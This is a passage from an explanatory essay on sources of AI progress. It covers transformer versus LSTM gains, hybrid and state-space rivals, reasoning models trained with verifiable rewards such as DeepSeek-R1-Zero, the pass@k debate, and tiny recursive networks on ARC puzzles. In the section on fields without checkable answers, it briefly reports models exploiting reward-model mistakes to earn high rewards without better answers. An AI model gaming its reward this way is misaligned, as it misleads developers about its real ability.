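Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a compute-equivalent gain of only 7.2× (95% confidence interval 3.3× to 45.7×). That is about 20% of the total gain from better methods, measured on a log scale. They estimated this by fitting a statistical model to the published results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, without training any new models.

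The two estimates disagree less than they seem to. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues assumed that every architecture has the same slope and that the transformer lowers avoidable loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. Under these assumptions, the transformer's gain can hardly grow with scale. It is 6.6× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 7.2× at 10<sup>25</sup>. The analysis would have counted any further advantage at larger scales as general progress over time. They also tried statistical models with changing slopes, which fitted the data about equally well, so the published results can't show which assumption is right. Direct experiments are better evidence about slopes, though these were small.

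Neither approach shows much about the role of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may have come from better data. The experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports this. It combined training methods from 2019 to 2025 with collections of text from the same years, at compute budgets of up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better text gave a 12× gain and better methods gave a 3.7× gain. Together they gave only about 15×, estimated from the annual rate the experiment found, so here too the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains (about 44×).

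All the methods in that experiment were versions of the transformer, so the 3.7× measures what six years of refinement achieved at a small scale. Many of those refinements also stop large training runs from failing, which lets developers use more computation. This is one of their main benefits, but the 3.7× hardly reflects it because the small models would have trained anyway.

### What separates recent models

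Models that companies have released show the same pattern, with large effects from computation and modest ones from shared methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, depended on its training compute, its release period and the company that made it.

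| Factor | Share of the differences in scores | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% (45% among major developers) | About 5,000× more for the top model over the period |
| Progress shared by all companies | 3–10%, depending on the sample | 7.5× |
| Company technique | 14–34% | Up to 61× between companies |
| Everything specific to one model | 32–47% | 41× between a company's efficient and inefficient models |

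Compute was even more important for the best models, accounting for 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Better methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

The company effects include better data and the use of larger models as teachers, which pass on knowledge, so it would be a mistake to read them as secret discoveries about reasoning. Mertens and colleagues estimated training compute from each model's size and the amount of text it read, so a small model that learned from a large one's answers looks more efficient than it is. The analysis also relies mainly on one test, though a mathematics test gave similar results, with somewhat larger gains from shared progress (11×). Almost all of the models are transformers, so the study measures how much companies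 gained within that architecture and can't show how much a new one would improve on it.

### Rivals to the transformer

The transformer's main weakness is the amount of computation needed to compare every pair of words, and most alternatives are designed to reduce it. State-space models such as Mamba, and a group of methods called linear attention, return to a fixed-size memory. They update it more simply than an LSTM does, so chips can process a whole training text in parallel. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. According to *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026), Mamba can generate text at five times a transformer's rate.

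Like the LSTM, these designs have a fixed-size memory that can't hold everything in a long text. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention nearly matches ordinary attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving information. Many developers therefore combine the two kinds of attention. In that study, hybrids with up to seven linear layers for each ordinary one had a lower loss than a pure transformer with the same amount of computation. Several recent Chinese models, including Qwen 3.5, are hybrids.

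The most careful comparison is *Olmo Hybrid*, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with a modern recurrent design, and trained the hybrid in almost the same way as the original. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, after training on 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text after 35% fewer.

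To find out whether this was a change of slope, they trained both designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the results to

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The slope for data, β, was 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid, too close to distinguish. When Merrill and colleagues set both slopes to 0.22 for both designs, the constant *B* was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. That is a drop of only 12%, but because the exponent is so small, it is worth (94.9 / 83.7)<sup>1/0.22</sup>, or about 1.8 times as much text.

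So the hybrid needs usefully less computation to reach a given loss, but there is no good evidence that it improves faster as computation grows. The projected reduction in the training text it needs does rise with model size, from 1.3× at 1 billion parameters to 1.9× at 70 billion, but these figures are extrapolations with wide margins of error. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the margin of error on the predicted difference in loss includes zero.

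The best current candidate for another change of slope is mixture-of-experts, an addition to the transformer. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it can be much larger without needing more computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues counted this as a constant gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with computation, but their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at only 10<sup>20</sup>.

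### Better reasoning or cheaper training?

If an LSTM could reach the same loss with 1,000 times the computation, perhaps the transformer only made the same intelligence cheaper.

Even an improvement in loss may be a poor measure of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that one variant, which changed how attention weights are calculated, had a loss only 2.4% above the standard design's, but its average benchmark score was 32.2%, compared with 48.3% for the standard design. Much of the loss on ordinary text depends on facts, spelling and style, so a model can lack an important ability and still have nearly the same loss. A small drop in loss could also hide a large gain in reasoning.

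The two architectures differ in what they can compute. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of five cups and keeps swapping the cups. A recurrent network can follow the ball by updating its memory after each swap. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for an unlimited number of swaps. But a transformer can look up one entry in a very long list, which a recurrent network can't do once the list no longer fits in its memory.

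Some problems need both abilities. For example, a computer program might swap several variables many times and then use one of them to choose an entry from a list. Merrill and colleagues proved, under the same conjecture, that neither design can solve this problem in general and that a hybrid can. They also trained small models on this problem, and only the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the number of swaps and the length of the list grew to 128.

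This success depended on a factor of 2 in the formula that updates the recurrent memory. Without it, an update that should swap two stored values replaces both with their average, so the memory loses track of which was which. The hybrid without the factor got 57% right on the hardest version, where guessing gets 50%. The compute-equivalent gain here has no finite value.

That is a qualitative improvement in the full sense, but a narrow one. It should help with computer code, but after its main training the large hybrid scored slightly lower on code than the transformer (17.1 against 19.6), and after a further stage it scored only slightly higher (32.9 against 32.1). A transformer can also follow the cups if it writes down where the ball is after each swap.

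The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was more useful. A transformer has direct access to everything earlier in the text, which lets it learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. The research that Merrill and colleagues cite suggests that transformers do this better than recurrent networks, probably because they have better recall. This ability is part of basic intelligence, so the transformer did more than save money. Nobody has measured how much of its improvement in loss reflects this ability.

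The number of operations also doesn't measure how long they take to run. An LSTM given 1,000 times the computation would still have to process each text one word at a time, so even a company that could pay for the chips might have to wait far too long for the result.

### Answers to the four questions

With knowledge and computation held fixed, ability still rose, at least if ability means predicting text. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same collection of text, and the transformers reached a lower loss for the same computation. This is cleaner evidence than AlphaGo Zero provides, though it comes from tiny models.

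The size of the gain depends on when we measure it. A gain of 77× in 2017 would equal about four years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, far below the 100 years AI Impacts required for a large discontinuity. The advantage then grew as people bought more chips, so one large idea produced what looked like years of steady improvement. The gain was also general. Within a few years, other researchers applied nearly the same architecture to images by cutting them into patches and treating each patch like a word.

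The transformer is a simple idea once known. Attention takes a few lines of code, and the architecture dropped recurrence. The original version was also nearly complete, since the later components that Gundlach and colleagues tested added little.

The transformer came 20 years after the LSTM, but the last step of the search took only three years. Earlier researchers might not have recognised the transformer's value if they had found it. If we extend the fitted curves downwards, the two designs tie at about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, which would have taken a desktop computer a day or more in 1997. That extrapolation is rough, but an LSTM could easily have looked like the better design at the time. Forethought argues that more computation makes such ideas easier to find, because by now even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

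Far more people have worked on language models since 2017 than before, but no published alternative to the transformer has clearly produced another change of slope as large. This suggests such ideas are rare or hard to find, but most researchers can only afford to test new designs on small models. Someone may already have published a better architecture and abandoned it because it did slightly worse than a transformer at the only size they could try.

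## Reasoning models: training language models to think before answering

Researchers have found no clear successor to the transformer, but since 2024 they have made language models much better at mathematics and programming by changing the training method. The new method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes reasoning that led to a correct answer more likely.

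Writing out the reasoning helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that has to answer immediately gets one pass through its layers. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it gets 1,000 more passes and can write down intermediate results, such as the ball's position in the shell game.

OpenAI previewed the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail a few months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

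### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The simplest of DeepSeek's reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as a base model, which means that DeepSeek had trained it only to predict text. It had 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer, and an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
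2. It writes 16 separate attempts.
3. A program rewards each attempt that has the right final answer, and adds a reward for following the format. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one and runs computer code on test cases. It takes no account of the reasoning.
4. Training makes the attempts that earned more than the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a score:

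score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. If we ignore the format reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

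DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, with 16 attempts per question. The total of 5.3 million attempts is slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. But AlphaGo Zero used tree search to find better moves for it to learn from, and R1-Zero had no equivalent. Its training gave every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including the useless ones.

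The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of reasoning to imitate at this stage.

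R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for ordinary users, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and several more stages of training.

### Why it took almost three years

R1-Zero's training method is short enough to describe on one page. Its reinforcement learning took only 101,000 GPU-hours, worth about $202,000, compared with roughly 2.7 million GPU-hours to train the base model.

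In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that language models solve harder problems when the prompt contains examples of step-by-step reasoning, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Within months, Eric Zelikman and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. This was already close to DeepSeek's method, but the model was far weaker, and no company released a model with large-scale training of this kind until o1.

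One probable reason for the delay is that the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts have a 93% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 1.6%, and almost all the computation is wasted. An early attempt with a weak base model could therefore have failed even though the method was sound.

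Many researchers had also tried to train a second network to grade the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided such graders for R1-Zero because it had found that models learn to exploit the graders' mistakes. As with AlphaGo Zero, part of the advance came from simplifying the method.

### Where the gain came from

R1-Zero could have improved by reasoning better per word, by writing more words, or by making better use of knowledge already in the base model. Comparing it with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant that DeepSeek made from the same base model, helps distinguish these possibilities.

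| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| Competition programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 70.0 | 24.7 |

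Scores on factual tests changed little, while scores in competition mathematics nearly doubled. New facts therefore can't explain much of R1-Zero's advantage, although the base model's knowledge was essential. DeepSeek says the base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. So the base model had been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

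*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) compares two Anthropic models to distinguish better reasoning from longer reasoning. Ord treats Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model and the earlier Sonnet 3.5 as the model it started from. He plots Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then draws a line through them to estimate how well it would do if it wrote no more than Sonnet 3.5. Any advantage over Sonnet 3.5 at that length is a gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer thinking.

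| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the full gain required up to 30 times as many tokens, and users pay for those tokens every time they ask a question.

The exact shares are uncertain because Anthropic hasn't confirmed which model Sonnet 3.7 started from, and because a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, though Ord found that curves gave broadly the same result. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed only about half of the gain to longer thinking. But they measured the training gain with Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode off, and the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of what they counted as better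 reasoning probably came from the extra length.

Other experiments suggest that length matters a great deal. After 8,200 rounds of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers, and both their accuracy and their length jumped. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) doubled the limit for a smaller model from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 rounds, the model's average answer grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500, and its AIME score rose from 55% to 62%.

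Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to extending Ord's conclusion to larger tasks, which take more tokens just as they take a person more hours. If a new model does a bigger job for the same fraction of what a human would cost, Redwood wouldn't count that as a gain from longer thinking. The objection doesn't affect Ord's three results, because both models answered the same questions. But it does mean that models' growing token use on long projects is poor evidence that their reasoning has stopped improving.

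A bigger difficulty is that extra thinking helps only a model that can use it well, which was also Hutter's point about faster minds. The older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. The simplest way to use more computation with a model that wasn't trained to think before answering is to let it try several times and take the most common answer. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, tested this with a small language model on 100 school mathematics problems. The model solved 58 with a single attempt at each and 62 with a vote among four attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

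So if training teaches a model to check its work and try another approach, some of what Ord attributes to longer thinking is also due to training, though how much is unclear. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that we can't tell from OpenAI's published results how much better o1 is than repeated sampling, though it guesses that o1 is better.

### Can training create new abilities?

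In Kaliaperumal's experiment, at least one of the four attempts was right on 79 of the 100 problems. The small model could solve many more problems than it got right by voting, but it couldn't identify which of its answers were correct. Reinforcement learning might mostly teach a model to produce on its first attempt the correct answers it could already produce occasionally.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* each time, then

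pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 70% but lowers the rate on B to 0.1%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 55% | almost 100% |
| After training | 35% | 51% | 61% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model solves more if both get hundreds.

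In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared openly available models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models always did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of problems, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

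Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two competition problems. They conclude that the training they studied made models more efficient at finding solutions but gave them no new ways of reasoning.

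By contrast, learning from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 let a small model solve more problems than before. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from a stronger model can add abilities that reinforcement learning can't. But R1 itself became a strong teacher partly through reinforcement learning. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that learning from a teacher works very well for small models, but that surpassing the teacher takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

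### Replies to Yue

Some researchers replied that the models in Yue's comparison hadn't trained long enough, or on the right problems. In *ProRL* (2025), another group at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 rounds on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can also exceed the base model's abilities through a curriculum, in which researchers choose the order of the problems.

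*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) explains how a model could gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds during training, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 1 in 8. It would then almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so further training on it can't improve pass@256. But that training still makes the model favour the solutions it already finds most often, and it may lose rarer ones that other problems need. In the paper's experiment, increasing the number of passes through the training problems from 5 to 20 raised pass@1 on two difficult tests from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

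They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This can work because, unlike DeepSeek's formula, theirs makes failed attempts less likely even when there is no success to compare them with. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both tests. With a refined version of this method, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of only three problems, from 16 to 19 out of 30. On three larger tests, pass@256 was equal to the base model's or less than half a point higher.

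Chen and colleagues called a problem "unsolvable" if the base model failed it 256 times, and they also found that ordinary training made some of these problems solvable. The base model may already have been able to solve some of them, because a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the dispute either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that showed no clear activity early in training but were active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic. Both can be true, since a model could learn new habits of reasoning without getting better at recognising mistakes.

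*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the most useful reply, which makes the two sides look closer. It points out that the chance of solving a long problem shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, because every step has to be right. A 50-step solution, for example, fails if any one of its steps is wrong.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
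| 80% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would almost certainly fail in all 256 attempts, while one at 95% would almost certainly succeed at least once. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore let the model solve a problem it had almost no chance of solving before, even though it could already do every step.

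AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example of this. A program that plays random moves has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game of Go, but nobody would say it already has the ability. A model should count as having an ability only if it can find the solution in a feasible number of attempts and someone could then pick out the right one. By that standard, reinforcement learning does create abilities, mostly by making existing skills reliable. None of these studies, most of which used small models, shows that it produces methods of reasoning unlike anything in the base model. They also can't rule this out for the largest models, which companies have trained for much longer.

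### Fields without checkable answers

If reinforcement learning improves reasoning in general, practice at mathematics should also help with tasks where programs can't reliably check the answers, such as history essays, legal advice and business decisions. DeepSeek even left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct.

R1-Zero did much worse than V3 on open-ended requests, but the comparison is unfair because R1-Zero had never learned to be a helpful assistant. A better test is a stage in the training of DeepSeek's later models, when DeepSeek took a model that had already learned from examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers. The model's AIME score rose from 59% to 74%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests open-ended requests, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%,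 and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

For the final model, DeepSeek also used a second network to reward helpful answers, and the AlpacaEval score reached 87.6%. But it used these rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds. When trained on these rewards for longer, the model tended to find answers that earned high rewards without being better, and in one experiment its programming got worse as its rewards rose. Tests like AlpacaEval measure what users prefer, which is partly a matter of style, so they may miss some improvements in reasoning.

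Newer models' gains are also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that letting models reason for longer had helped most with complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Leading models still struggled with some apparently simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture or reasoning about physical space.

Progress in software repair suggests that abilities grow most where developers train them. R1-Zero was barely better than V3 at repairing real software, which DeepSeek blamed on too little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because checking each attempt took a long time. According to Kaliaperumal, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. By then developers had made software repair a main target, though they had also improved their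 models in many other ways.

Even among puzzles with checkable answers, skills don't always transfer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which the previous record was 7.8%. But Kaliaperumal reports that on Witness, an independent set of puzzles, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, one of them also from Anthropic. He suspects the model was trained on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. If a nearly fourfold lead can disappear on a different set of puzzles, we shouldn't assume that progress in mathematics carries over to law or politics. This evidence is only indirect, though. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on checkable problems, with experts judging its work in other fields.

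### Answers to the four questions

Ord estimates that training models to reason raised their ability by only 4 to 9 percentage points when the length of the answer is fixed. The training hardly changed their knowledge, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added only about 4% to the computation used in training. Most of the improvement appeared only when the model also used more computation to answer, though learning to use that computation well is arguably part of basic intelligence.

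Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the compute-equivalent gain of early reasoning models at roughly 10× on three tests of mathematics and science. This figure excludes the cost of longer answers, so it overstates the gain for anyone who pays for them. Reasoning models improved at mathematics, programming and science, a far more general gain than AlphaGo Zero's, but they improved much less on open-ended requests.

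The change was very simple. It requires a prompt, a program to check answers and a short formula, and it doesn't change the architecture. But the method can be this simple only because the base model has already learned so much.

**How much search did it take?** A small-scale version of training models to think before answering appeared within months of chain-of-thought prompting, and o1 followed less than three years after chain-of-thought prompting. DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, published similar methods in January 2025, which suggests the idea was no longer hard to find once base models were good enough. Most of the effort had gone into building those base models, which developers would have built anyway.

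## Very small recursive networks on abstract puzzles

In 2025, two networks with only 27 million and 7 million parameters beat DeepSeek-R1 on a well-known test of abstract reasoning without building on a base model. Other researchers later analyzed the 27-million-parameter network and found that most of its success was not due to its apparently new architecture for reasoning.

### The ARC puzzles

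The AI researcher François Chollet published the test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, the squares inside each closed loop are yellow, but loops with gaps are unchanged. The new grid is larger and its loops have different shapes, but a person can usually see straight away which squares to colour.

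Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle has its own rule and needs little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as shape and number, so ARC comes closer to testing basic intelligence than most AI benchmarks do. There are now three versions. The rules in ARC-AGI-2 (2025) take more steps to work out than those in the original, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, describes ARC-AGI-3 (2026) as a set of "video-game-like environments". In these, the player also has to discover the goal.

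### How a network revises its answer

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the larger network, HRM. It has two parts, modelled loosely on the brain. A slow part plans and a fast part works out the details, then an outer loop feeds the result back in for another round.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two parts with one network of only two layers, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps a current answer and a set of notes, both as lists of numbers, and revises them as follows:

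1. The network takes in the question, its current answer and its notes, and updates the notes. It does this six times.
2. It takes in the answer and the notes, without the question, and produces a new answer.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 twice more. That makes 21 passes through two layers, as deep as an ordinary network of 42 layers.
4. In training, a program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the network, which then starts again from its latest answer and notes.

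The network can go through this whole cycle up to 16 times, for a total depth of 672 layers. It also learns to predict whether its answer is right, so training can move on to another puzzle early.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so one wrong square can spoil a grid, but TRM can change any square in a later cycle. When Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate answers, HRM seemed to solve Sudoku by guessing and backing out of dead ends, and ARC puzzles by improving the grid little by little.

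### Scores, data and computation

Jolicoeur-Martineau compared the small networks with the large models of the time.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | Not published | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary small transformer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
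| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

These scores overstate how well the small networks do, because they come from a public set of puzzles. When ARC Prize ran HRM on hidden puzzles, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, so it no longer beat o3-mini-high. ARC Prize thought the drop was on the high side of normal, but too small to suggest that HRM had simply memorised the public puzzles.

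The small networks had also trained specifically for this test. For ARC-AGI-1, they learned from 960 puzzles, including the examples (but not the answers) from the 400 test puzzles. The researchers created up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting, shifting or recolouring the grids. To answer a test puzzle, the network solved all of its variants and submitted the two most common answers as its two attempts.

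*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a small network can still need a lot of computation, because it uses the same parameters repeatedly. One pass of TRM over a 30 by 30 grid takes about 2 × 7 million × 900, or 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup>, operations. With 336 passes for each of 1,000 variants of a puzzle, the total is about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup>. If DeepSeek-R1 writes 10,000 tokens about the same puzzle and uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, it needs about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup>. By this rough estimate, TRM does about six times as much arithmetic per puzzle as DeepSeek-R1.

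Training TRM took about 288 GPU-hours, compared with 2.7 million for the base model of DeepSeek's R1. But R1 can attempt any puzzle, while TRM has to train on each new set. Even 288 GPU-hours was well over the limit for the 2025 ARC contest, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

### What made HRM work

Wang and colleagues credited HRM's two-level design with roughly doubling the score of an ordinary transformer, but HRM also had an outer loop that the transformer lacked. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes experiments that separated the effects of the two. The table gives approximate scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, some as reported by Jolicoeur-Martineau.

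| Change to HRM | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the two-level design with an ordinary transformer, but keep the outer loop | 39% | 36% |
| Remove the outer loop | 39% | 19% |
| Train only on examples from the test puzzles | 41% | 31% |

HRM's two-level design added only a few points over a transformer with the same number of parameters, and ARC Prize hadn't tuned the transformer's settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

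The outer loop was much more important. A single round of revision added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training rather than when answering. ARC Prize took a network trained with up to 16 rounds and made it answer in one. It still scored over 15 points more than a network trained with one round, although both did the same amount of work to answer.

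HRM kept about three-quarters of its score when it trained only on the test puzzles' examples, so little of the score came from general skills learned on other puzzles. ARC Prize guesses that a separate network for each puzzle would score about 21%, the same as an earlier system called CompressARC. The variants were essential, but 300 per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

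When HRM answers a puzzle, it also gets only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle and variant, not the puzzle's examples, so it must already have learned which rule belongs to that label. TRM works the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy falls to zero if the label is blank or random. A person can work out a new puzzle's rule from its examples in a minute, but these networks have to be trained again.

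### Was recursion necessary?

ARC Prize's results suggested that the small steps inside each round barely mattered. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they could matter a lot if the network was trained properly. To save memory, HRM traced its errors back through only the last two of its six steps. TRM traces its errors back through a full sequence of seven passes. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, this change alone raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

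Other simplifications helped. Using one network instead of two added 5 points on Sudoku. Using two layers instead of four, with more passes to compensate, added 8. Larger networks did worse because they memorised the 1,000 training puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps because it makes a network deep without giving it more parameters to memorise with, but has no theory to support this.

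TRM's lead over HRM was much smaller on ARC, at about 4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer has since caught up. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming GPU. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like TRM, it trained on the test puzzles' examples and learned a label for each puzzle, but it wrote its answers token by token.

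So the 21% that Wang and colleagues got from an ordinary transformer was far below what such a network could do. They had compared a carefully developed new design with a weak version of the old one. This is an easy mistake to make, because getting the best out of any design takes a lot of work, and people who have just invented one have little reason to do that work for a competing one.

Scores this low may not require a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules to explain the examples. It scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

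### From puzzles to language

Much of the follow-up work has simplified the small networks further or changed their parts. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), for example, combines TRM with Mamba-2, a rival to the transformer. But the idea would matter far more if it improved language models, which must handle many kinds of problem.

The closest equivalent is a looped language model, which puts each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one. Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues reported in late 2025 that looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. Looping made the models better at combining the facts they had but didn't let them store more, which is how an improvement in basic intelligence should look. But each token went through the layers four times, so the larger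 model did about as much arithmetic as an ordinary one with 10 billion parameters. Looping therefore saved memory, but there is little sign that it saved computation.

### Current scores

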